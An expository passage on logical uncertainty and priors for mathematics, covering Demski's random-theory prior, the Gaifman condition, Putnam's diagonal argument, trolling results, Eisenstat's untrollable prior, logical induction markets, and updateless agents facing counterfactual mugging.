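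A full language also has sentences that imply not-A, such as "not-A and B", and weighting them all equally would bring A back to 1/2. But Demski's grammar makes not-A less likely than A, because "not" is an extra symbol. If the grammar produces "not" with probability 1/4, then A is four times as likely to come up as not-A. With only these two candidates, A has probability 4/5. A language with a basic word for "finite" has to express "infinite" as "not finite", so it favors the claim that something is finite, and the reverse holds if the basic word is "infinite". The choice of language matters here much as the choice of machine does for Solomonoff's prior. Demski conjectured that when his prior is used to predict sequences, it is loosely equivalent to a variant of Solomonoff's, meaning that either might need several times as much evidence as the other to reach the same conclusion.

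*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes another way to build a theory at random, due to Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. Their procedure goes through a list of every possible axiom and skips any that the theory so far already proves or disproves. For each of the others, it randomly adds either the axiom or its negation. Suppose each choice is a fair coin toss. If A comes before "A and B" on the list, A has probability 1/2. If "A and B" comes first, the procedure accepts it with probability 1/2, and A follows. If the procedure rejects it, A is still open and gets its own toss, so A's total probability is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. The prior therefore depends on the order of the list, and logic does not determine which order is right.

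No computer can run Demski's procedure exactly, because no algorithm can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski showed that a computer can approximate it by building many random theories, searching each for contradictions for a limited time, and removing a sentence when it finds a contradiction. The computer then counts how often a sentence A enters a theory before not-A does, and searches for longer on each round. The proportion approaches the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is at any point.

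### Learning a general truth

A prior for mathematics should let a reasoner learn general laws from their instances, and coherence alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a reasoner has a list of ravens and gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of 0.1. After she sees that the first n ravens are black, her credence in the law is 0.1 divided by her prior probability that the first n would be black. This prior probability falls as n grows. If it approaches 0.1, her credence in the law approaches 1. But if it levels off at 0.2, her credence in the law will never exceed 1/2. In that case, she has given a prior probability of 0.1 to the possibility that every raven on the list is black but some raven not on the list isn't.

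The Gaifman condition rules out this second case. It requires the probability that everything has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things have it. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) includes this condition among the desirable properties of a prior over sentences. Another is that every sentence that could be true gets positive probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

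These two requirements conflict in their strongest forms, as the sentence "PA is inconsistent" shows. It means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. The sentence is true in some non-standard models of PA, so it "could be true" in the logician's sense. But for each ordinary number, PA proves that the number does not code such a proof. A prior that is certain of PA's theorems and meets the Gaifman condition must therefore give "PA is inconsistent" probability 0, even though the axioms do not refute it.

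Hutter and colleagues therefore adopted a weaker rule about which sentences need positive probability, and proved that some priors satisfy everything on their revised list. There are many such priors. When a reasoner's knowledge does not settle all the probabilities, they recommend changing a starting prior as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy. This can give a unique answer, but only after someone has chosen the starting prior.

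### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam raised a different problem in a 1963 critique of Carnap. He showed that every computable method of prediction misses some computable pattern. Given any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit, we can build a new sequence one digit at a time. At each step, we run the program on the digits so far. If it gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, we write 0. Otherwise we write 1.

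Because the program is computable, so is the sequence, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every digit. But the program never gives the digit that comes next a probability above 1/2. For a Bayesian, this means the prior probability of the first n digits is at most 1/2^n. If she is coherent, she can't consider the hypothesis that the sequence always follows this rule more probable than the first n digits it implies. Since this holds for every n, the hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

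Another computable prior could give that hypothesis positive probability, but Putnam's construction would then produce a different sequence that the new prior fails to learn. Therefore, no computable prior can learn every computable pattern. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's prior, but only because no program can compute that prior.

### The 2026 theorems on arithmetic

Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic with a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible enough to serve as the design for a learning machine. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) took the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, and asked how close to computable a prior over that language could be.

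They prove that exactly one coherent prior over sentences of pure arithmetic assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition. This prior assigns probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the standard natural numbers and 0 to every false one.

The proof starts with sentences that a finite calculation can check. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so their probabilities must be 1 and 0. The proof then considers sentences of the form "some number has property F", where F can be checked for each number. If some number has F, the sentence has probability 1. If none does, then "one of the first n numbers has F" has probability 0 for every n, so the sentence has probability 0 by the Gaifman condition. Repeating this reasoning for sentences with one more "every" or "some" each time covers the whole language.

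This is the kind of uniqueness result that participants in the debate about evidence were looking for, since a few plausible requirements exclude every prior but one. But this prior leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no such formula can define this prior either. The prior is therefore not computable, because such a formula can define any computable prior.

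Gaifman and Marc Snir, who worked in this framework in 1982, knew of the difficulty. They counted a prior as definable if its values are definable for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this abandons Putnam's first condition, since no definition would then cover the arithmetic in a scientific theory. They also prove that anyone who considers only models whose elements all have names, as the ordinary numbers do, is committed to the Gaifman condition. A coherent reasoner therefore has to give some weight to non-standard models to remain uncertain about arithmetic.

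If we instead drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence and certainty about PA's theorems, there are infinitely many priors that a computer can approach in the limit. One way to build such a prior is to go through a list of all sentences, accepting each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, and accepting its negation if they do. The result is a complete theory, meaning that it contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence on the list. Starting from different empirical assumptions gives different theories, and a weighted average of several of them is a prior that can learn by conditioning.

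A program can produce a series of estimates that converges on such a prior, but it can never tell how far any estimate is from the final value. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues conclude that without any such information, these priors are useless to finite reasoners.

They also prove that this is the best possible. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired accuracy, a coherent prior that is certain of PA's theorems. Another program could then go through all sentences and, for each one, choose the sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability together with everything chosen so far. At least one of them always does, so the search ends. The choices would form a complete and consistent theory containing PA, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows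 that no program can list such a theory. A program that produced only rising lower bounds would not help either, because a lower bound on the probability of not-A gives an upper bound on the probability of A.

A computable prior over arithmetic must therefore either be incoherent or assign some theorems a probability below 1. Mercier and colleagues suggest keeping only a requirement like Garber's, that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. A prior that ignored every logical relation would be easy to compute, but it would leave little reason to use a logical language.

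### Trolling a Bayesian mathematician

Demski had already tried a compromise of this kind. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, the random procedure checks for contradictions only within a limited logic of provability, where an algorithm can always determine whether there is one. The resulting prior is computable. The reasoner learns the rest of mathematics by conditioning on proofs, and a proof counts equally whether it comes from her own theorem prover or from another computer.

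Unfortunately, the order of the proofs can matter a great deal. Suppose a mathematician has credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C and treats them as independent. She then sees a proof that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. The remaining cases are "A and B", with probability 1/4, and not-A, with probability 1/2, so her credence in A drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

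Next she sees a proof that not-A implies C. This removes half of the weight on not-A and leaves A and not-A equal, so her credence in A goes back to 1/2. Someone with a supply of such theorems, all of them true, could choose to show her only the first kind. After ten of them, each with a new B, the odds on A would be 1 to 1,024. Ten of the second kind would then bring the odds back to even, and ten more would make them 1,024 to 1.

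Demski calls this trolling, and *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that there is always another suitable theorem. The version for reasoners who condition directly on theorems is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It covers any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and assigns a nonzero probability to every theorem of PA. For any sentence A with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, the troll looks for a theorem B to which the reasoner assigns probability at most 1/2 given A. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is also a theorem, and learning it at least halves the odds on A.

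Such a B always exists. Suppose instead that every theorem had probability above 1/2 given A. Every refutable sentence is the negation of a theorem, so it would have probability below 1/2. A program could then separate all theorems from all refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, which logicians have proved no program can do.

Conditioning on "it is provable that A implies B", as Demski's own prior requires, changes the details but does not solve the problem. For some sentences that PA can't settle, the troll can make the mathematician's credence swing forever between values as close as he likes to 0 and 1. He can also make her almost certain of the wrong answer to a question she will eventually settle by proof.

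One response is that mathematicians do sometimes reason like this, and reasonably so. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size (the Banach-Tarski theorem). Someone who learns this may well become less confident in the axiom. A single such step looks sensible, but when a troll chooses the theorems, the mathematician's credence reflects the troll's choices and gives her little information about A.

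The problem can also arise without a hostile person. Demski's main worry was that mathematicians might troll themselves, since they have to decide which proofs to look for and could happen to choose a misleading series.

Another response is that the mathematician should consider how her informant chooses what to show her. Someone who sees only red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend picked them at random or picked only red ones. Demski found the suggestion plausible but had no good way to model it. A later post, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result that would block some versions of the suggestion. The troll does not have to halve the odds each time, so a weaker troll can use theorems with a smaller effect. If each one cuts the odds by a tenth, 66 of them will cut the odds by a factor of about 1,000. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*,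 Demski called his choice of provability logic as a model of bounded rationality "highly questionable", partly because of the trolling theorem.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian prior that a troll cannot push arbitrarily far. Demski's account of it, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, starts from the familiar random procedure, with an even weaker check. A new sentence only has to avoid contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone. A computer can always carry out this check, so the prior is computable.

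Eisenstat's main change was to treat the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner will learn truths. When the reasoner sees a proof of "A implies B", she conditions on that sentence being the next one in the sequence, not just on its being somewhere in it. She still expects the sentence after it to be a fresh random draw, with the same chances as before except that contradictions are now excluded.

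Suppose that A, not-A, B and not-B are equally likely to come next, considering only these four sentences, and that the reasoner has learned that A implies B. If A comes next, it is true. If not-A or not-B comes next, A is false. If B comes next, A and not-A remain equally likely. Her credence in A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8, whereas ordinary conditioning would have lowered it to 1/3.

The difference is small with one theorem but matters when there are many. If A has a 0.1 chance of being drawn at each step, its probability cannot fall below 0.1 unless the sentences already announced contradict it, because A might be drawn next. If not-A also has a 0.1 chance, no sequence of implications can move the reasoner's credence in A outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 until the announced sentences settle whether A is true.

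Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For a given set of drawing chances, the limit depends only on which sentences she eventually learns, not on the order in which she learns them. If she eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent and gives them all probability 1. This is compatible with the 2026 theorems, because her credences at any finite time are computable but do not give every theorem probability 1, while the limit is not computable.

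These benefits come with a drawback, which readers discussed in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. The chances of being drawn sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the guaranteed range extends below 0.01, and for a typical long sentence it is so wide that it offers almost no protection. One commenter found it unnatural to protect a few sentences when mathematics contains infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike.

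The fixed chances also prevent the reasoner from learning about her source. However many implications against A someone shows her, she still expects the next sentence to be an ordinary random draw. This makes her resistant to trolling, but it would also keep her from learning the pattern of an honest informant. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a richer version of Eisenstat's prior. It takes as its model a modification of Demski's prior that draws programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, so some infinite patterns have positive probability from the start.

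Eisenstat's prior shows that a computable prior updated by Bayesian conditioning can resist unlimited trolling. These properties don't determine a unique prior, because the construction works with any assignment that gives every sentence a nonzero chance of being drawn. Different assignments lead to different credences, including different final credences in sentences that PA leaves open. Logical inductors also avoid trolling, but without conditioning on a fixed prior.

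### Using a correct formula

Even if someone found a convincing argument that one formula gives the correct prior for mathematics, a reasoner with limited computing power could not follow it exactly. She would have to calculate the probability the formula assigns to the sentence she cares about, which is itself a mathematical problem and may take longer to solve than she has.

In the meantime she has to guess. If she thinks the formula is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.2, she will bet as if the probability were 0.55, which the formula certainly doesn't give. Her 0.55 depends on her credences about the formula's value as well as on the formula. She could use the formula to get a credence for the sentence "the formula gives 0.9", but that would take another calculation, possibly as long as the first. At some point she has to rely on credences that did not come from the formula.

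Demski met this problem when he tried to improve the approximations to his 2012 prior, which could behave unreasonably for a long time before they converged. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), he considered treating the search for contradictions as if it were random. For example, any set of sentences might have a 1/4 chance of being found inconsistent at the first step, with the chance halving at each later step, for a total of 1/2. The result is computable, and according to its own probabilities, an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But real contradictions are not random, so in practice the estimates may drift in a predictable direction. Demski acknowledged that the method needs a good approximate distribution over logic to start with, which is what it was meant to produce.

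A defender of uniqueness can reply that the formula would still be the standard for judging her credences, just as the true digit is the standard for judging a guess about pi. She would know what to compute if she had more time. But that does not settle what she should believe before the computation is finished. Two people who accept the same formula can have different credences because one has computed for longer, or because they guessed differently about the part they had not computed. Unless the formula comes with a rule for such guesses that they can follow, it gives neither grounds for calling the other irrational.

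## Logical induction: a standard that many reasoners can meet

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a test for how a reasoner's probabilities develop over time. Any reasoner that passes this test is called a logical inductor. The test does not require a particular starting point, whereas the proposals so far begin with a prior and have to show that it is the right one.

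The test is a weakened form of the Dutch book argument. The original is too strict for mathematics, because a bookie who has computed a digit of pi can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who hasn't. In the version by Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner fails only if a bookie can efficiently work out bets that make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner who passes may still lose money through ignorance, but won't keep losing it forever to the same strategy.

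### Prices, theorems and traders

The reasoner acts as a market in sentences. Every day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. A theorem prover slowly outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n characters.

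A trader is a program that buys or sells shares each day based on their prices, and the market must accept its orders. The trader must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many of the trader's shares will be in sentences that are still open. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems announced so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives a total value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

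Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem prover proves the sentence, the trader risks only the finite sum it has spent. After that, every share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave the price at 50 cents forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither proves nor refutes either one alone. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem prover announces "A or B", every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could do this every day would exploit the market without estimating how likely A is.

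### Building a logical inductor

Prices have to allow for the traders' orders, but the orders depend on the prices. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so buyers profit, and false at 50 cents, so sellers profit. Like Putnam's diagonal sequence, it is constructed to make the predictor wrong. A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would win every time. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

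Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List all the efficient traders, and let trader number k start trading on day k.
2. Give each trader a series of separate accounts that can lose at most $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that might break the limit.
3. Combine all the accounts into one large trader, in which the account of trader k with limit $b has a weight of 2^-(k+b).
4. On each day n, search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

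Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the search will succeed. By this theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices, and the map raises the price of whatever the large trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. At a point that the map does not move, the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds one close enough to such a point.

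The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on keep the large trader's total gain below $1. The weighted loss limits add up to $2, so all the other accounts together can lose at most $2 to any one account. An account with weight w therefore never makes more than 3/w dollars. For the tenth trader's $5 account, that limit is 3 × 2^15, or about $98,000. Every efficient trader is on the list, so none can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

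### A trader in the digits of pi

Suppose that each day brings a new sentence saying that some digit of pi is a 7, with the digits so far apart that nobody can compute one by the time its sentence comes up. Suppose also that the market always prices the new sentence at 5 cents. One trader buys a share when the price is below 8 cents, then waits for the theorem prover to settle that digit before buying another. (To keep its orders continuous, it buys gradually less as the price nears 8 cents.)

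If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, this trader pays $50 for a thousand shares and gets back about $100. Waiting limits its risk. A trader who bought a share every day without waiting could face growing possible losses, because its shares in digits not yet settled might all be worthless.

In the algorithm, the price can stay at 5 cents only while other traders sell to this one. The sellers lose an average of 5 cents per share and have limited funds, so eventually they can't match its orders. The large trader could then gain at any price where this trader still buys, so the algorithm has to raise the price to about 8 cents. Traders who buy at up to 9 or 9.9 cents push the price higher, and traders who sell above 10 cents keep it from rising much beyond that.

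Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each new sentence approaches 10 cents if no efficient method can pick out digits that are 7 more or less than a tenth of the time. When the theorem prover settles a digit, the price of its sentence moves to $0 or $1.

This gives a principled reason for the credence of 1/10 that seemed reasonable for a distant digit of pi, because no efficient bettor can beat it in the long run. But the argument applies to an endless series of digits, so it doesn't determine the credence for the 10^100th digit in particular.

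### What every logical inductor learns

Other guarantees can be proved the same way, by describing a trader who would profit if they failed. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. Prices therefore converge, and nobody can keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever, as a troll can with the probabilities of some Bayesian mathematicians. The limiting prices are coherent, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

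Like Demski's 2012 procedure, logical inductors are coherent in the limit, but they also learn patterns among theorems before those theorems are proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but this can be proved from the axioms only for each input n separately, by a calculation that might take 10^n days. The price of the nth such sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these sentences at, say, 95 cents and collecting $1 when they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to $1, even when the right output cannot be predicted.

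In the long run, a logical inductor also stays uncertain about any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and the sentence's final price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would own more and more shares in a sentence that might still be true, so their possible value would have no limit.

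"PA is consistent" is one such sentence. For any computable schedule of proof lengths, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that no proof within the day's length contains a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to the general claim in the limit is below 1, so it violates the Gaifman condition on learning general laws. No computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can meet this condition, because no program can even approach the one prior that Mercier and colleagues showed to meet it for PA.

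### No deadline for learning

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, says that logical inductors achieve universal empirical induction "given enough time to think". The guarantees do not specify how much time is enough.

No program can take any theorem and any margin, however small, and give a date after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price met its deadlines. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof, and if it isn't, its final price is below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline.

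The trader in digits of pi shows how slow learning can be. It buys its second share only after the theorem prover has settled the first digit, and it may have to buy many shares before the other traders run out of money. If each digit takes far longer to compute than the one before, the price could stay wrong for longer than the universe has existed.

The final prices of a logical inductor for PA are therefore a prior of the kind that Mercier and colleagues judged useless to finite reasoners. Defenders of logical induction can reply that an inductor learns some patterns long before proofs are available, but they can't say when it will start to do so.

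The algorithm is also far too slow to run, since it searches by brute force through price lists for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", and compare them to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Their algorithm also cannot direct its effort towards a question someone wants answered.

David Corfield raised this last point in the discussion of Yuan's post. He thought that one of the most interesting questions in the field was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and that much of the answer lay in analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if a program can quickly generate two lists of sentences whose paired entries are usually both true or both false, a logical inductor will learn to use one list to predict the other. The mathematician Mike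 Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be written as paired lists.

The same limit affects a use of logical induction that Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*. He considers programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too, and suggests using logical induction to assign a probability while they have no proof. A program that meets one opponent needs a good probability for one sentence by a certain time, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that.

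### Learning without conditioning on proofs

A Bayesian mathematician who conditions on proofs carries her prior with her, including any possibility that it wrongly ruled out.

New theorems affect a logical inductor's prices by making some traders richer and others poorer, which changes the orders they can afford. The inductor does not calculate today's prices by conditioning yesterday's on those theorems. Prices can also move on a day without relevant theorems, because new traders join and old ones have more time to compute.

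Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that differs from a logical inductor on only finitely many days is also a logical inductor. An early mistake, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, therefore doesn't disqualify a market.

The market does not learn by conditioning, but on any day one can still compute a probability for A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. Early on, the result may be nonsense. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100%. They prove that the capped ratios, taken day by day, form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. Conditioning is therefore a reliable way to explore an assumption in the long run.

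### Many inductors

The criterion allows a logical inductor to have any prices on any finite set of days. For example, one logical inductor could price "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7" at 10 cents every day until the theorem prover settles the digit, while another prices it at 90 cents.

Even the algorithm doesn't determine a single set of prices. Someone has to choose the order of the traders and their weights. More than one list of prices may also be good enough on a given day, and the algorithm uses the first one it finds. Someone must also decide which traders count as efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any polynomial running time but note that a stricter limit, such as n², would give a faster inductor that learned less.

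All logical inductors for the same axioms eventually agree about what the axioms prove or refute, but they can disagree about sentences the axioms leave open. No theorem will ever settle a bet on such a sentence, so traders who are wrong about it need not lose their money, and the final price can depend on how much money each side started with.

Two logical inductors can disagree permanently. Suppose the axioms do not mention a statement X, and one inductor's price for X settles at 60 cents. Now swap X and not-X everywhere in its price lists. Any trader who could exploit the new market could have exploited the old one by making the same swap in its orders, so the new market is also a logical inductor, and its price for X settles at 40 cents. Disagreement would still be possible if every such statement were priced at 50 cents. Across a long series of these statements, a logical inductor must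 give simple patterns, such as all true, more than an equal share of probability, and similar swaps can move the extra share to other patterns.

### Whether the choice of prior has gone away

One reading of these results is that a standard for learning makes the search for a right prior unnecessary. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, but it also turned out to have ten other properties from their list of proposed requirements for good reasoning. Every logical inductor has these properties, which include approximate coherence and good calibration. On this reading, an inductor doesn't need the right starting prices, because it corrects wrong ones as it learns.

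The other reading is that the choice has only moved into the weights on traders. Moving a trader from 10th to 110th on the list raises the ceiling on its profits by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, so it can collect far more money before the market's prices have to change. The same factor appeared when a 100-bit translator separated two of Solomonoff's machines. Two people with differently ordered lists might disagree all their lives, and the criterion gives no way to decide whose order is better.

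The second reading seems right for anyone who needs an answer by a certain date, because the criterion permits any price on that date. But a poor choice of weights is less harmful than a prior that excludes the truth. A trader who buys both A and not-A whenever their combined price is below $1 corrects an inconsistency without needing to know which is true. Giving that trader too little weight delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. The weights can have a permanent effect only where the axioms leave the answer open.

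The variety of logical inductors does not prove that several priors are equally rational. A market that prices everything at zero on day 23 can still satisfy the logical induction criterion, though that day's prices are clearly unreasonable. A believer in uniqueness can therefore accept the criterion and look for further requirements that only one inductor meets. Those requirements would have to pick out one way of ordering and weighting the traders, which resembles the problem Müller failed to solve when he looked for a natural weighting of universal machines.

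## Why deciding by the prior alone makes its choice matter more

Logical inductors eventually correct most of their bad early probabilities, and Bayesians who start with very different priors often come to agree. An updateless agent can learn just as much, but it still follows the policy that was best according to its prior. If the prior was bad, the agent may keep acting on probabilities it no longer believes.

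### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor will never make another offer. The agent had no warning, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing.

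An updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost $100 and bring nothing. An updateless agent compares policies by the prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. If the prior gives heads a probability of p, paying is worth $10,000p − $100(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%.

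In a symmetrical version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 whichever side comes up, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead after either result, and one that never pays gets nothing, so paying is better whatever the probability of heads. In Nesov's version, the agent that pays does better than the one that never pays after heads and worse after tails, so the case for paying depends on the prior probabilities of heads and tails.

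*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, since the agent in the story already knows that the coin landed tails. Abram Demski answers in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that people who discuss such problems construct a suitable prior without saying so. They read that the coin landed tails, then give the agent a prior with even odds and nothing else in it.

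A real agent's prior would contain other possibilities. One reader of Nesov's post imagined an opposite predictor, which pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused the first one. Paying is worth $4,950 if the agent meets the first predictor, and refusing is worth $10,000 if it meets the second, so refusing is the better policy if the second predictor is more than about half as likely as the first. An updateless agent has to keep weighing both predictors even after it has met the first, while an updateful agent can then ignore the second. Other readers replied with claims about the prior. They said that the second predictor is far less likely, or that a third one, which rewards agents for paying, would cancel it out.

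### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor finds that this digit is 8, which is even, so it asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. Demski calls this counterlogical mugging.

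The condition for the reward is now a counterlogical. The next digit of pi is 5, so an offer about that digit would require the predictor to work out what the agent would have done if 5 had been even, or if pi had been different. Nesov's predictor replaces the step in the agent's program that checks the digit with the answer "even" and runs the result, because the unedited program would compute that the digit is odd.

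This works if the program has one such step. It is much less clear how to edit a program so that it treats 1 as even, since that change would affect almost everything the program does with numbers. One commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what the agent would have done, and that the result depends on how someone wrote the predictor.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Scott Garrabrant, describes a similar case that avoids this difficulty. An agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows the value of a certain bit, but the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward as long as the predictor expects it to take the $5 given that the bit is 0. This conditional belief is well defined because the predictor is uncertain about the bit. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 will take the $10. The predictor foresees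 this, so the agent misses the large reward whenever the bit is 1.

A digit also differs from a coin because the predictor may have looked it up in advance. A predictor that asked only about digits it knew to be even could make a hundred offers and collect $10,000 from an agent that always paid. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the predictor's decision to make the offer does not depend on the digit. The predictor could ensure this by choosing the digit's position at random, but the random choice would then serve the same purpose as a coin toss, and the agent could pay without any special theory of logical uncertainty.

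### The argument for an unchanging logical prior

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a post on LessWrong, argues that an agent should pay even when the digit has become obvious to it. The argument has these steps:

1. A good decision theory always does what the agent would have committed itself to doing in advance.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a program that will later decide on the agent's behalf.
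3. Suppose an agent has to write a program that will face counterlogical mugging, with all gains and losses going to the agent. The agent can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to.
4. The only thing the agent has to settle is whether the program pays when asked.
5. Settling this amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
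6. An agent that gives "odd" a probability of 1/2 accepts the bet, so it writes a program that pays.
7. By the first step, any agent in the program's position should also pay, even after proving that the digit is even.

If this is right, the agent needs a logical prior that it uses forever. A question that was open when it adopted the prior may later look as simple as 2 + 2, and the agent will still make sacrifices for the case where the answer was different. The post calls this conclusion startling and raises the question of how to escape it.

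An agent that decides by a fixed prior could still use its calculations. Suppose someone offers it an even-money bet of $100 on the digit and lets it choose a side. If its prior gives even odds, always choosing "odd" wins nothing on average, while computing the digit and betting on the answer wins $100 in either case, so the agent does the calculation. In counterlogical mugging, the calculation doesn't help it choose, because it can already tell from the predictor's request that the digit is even.

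Readers questioned the first step. One pointed out that no way of making decisions is best in every possible world, because some world might punish agents for using it. A weaker claim is that an updateless agent would have no reason to redesign itself. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when updateless agents preserve their own design.

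Another objection is that the agent learns different kinds of things from a coin toss and from calculating a digit. An updateless agent can treat a coin toss as showing which world it is in, out of a fixed collection of possible worlds, some with heads and some with tails. It cares about all of them, so learning which one it is in gives it no reason to abandon the others. But a calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible, so nobody in them can benefit. One commenter on the 2012 post concluded that the agent should not pay.

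This is a good reason to care less about the "odd" case after the calculation, but it doesn't change what the agent would want beforehand. While the agent can't tell which case is impossible, it will still write a program that pays. Someone who accepts the objection therefore has to give up the first step and allow that an agent may rightly refuse to do what it would have committed to earlier.

### Why the prior has lasting effects

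Suppose that one agent's prior gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.5 and another's gives it 0.005. Both then calculate that the digit is even. This would end the disagreement between ordinary Bayesians. But if both agents are updateless and face the predictor, the first assigns the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950 and pays, while the second assigns it −$49.50 and refuses. Although they agree about the digit of pi, no further evidence about it will bring their choices together.

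The logical induction criterion permits any prices on day 100, so an updateless agent that took its prior from that day would go on using those prices, however bad they were.

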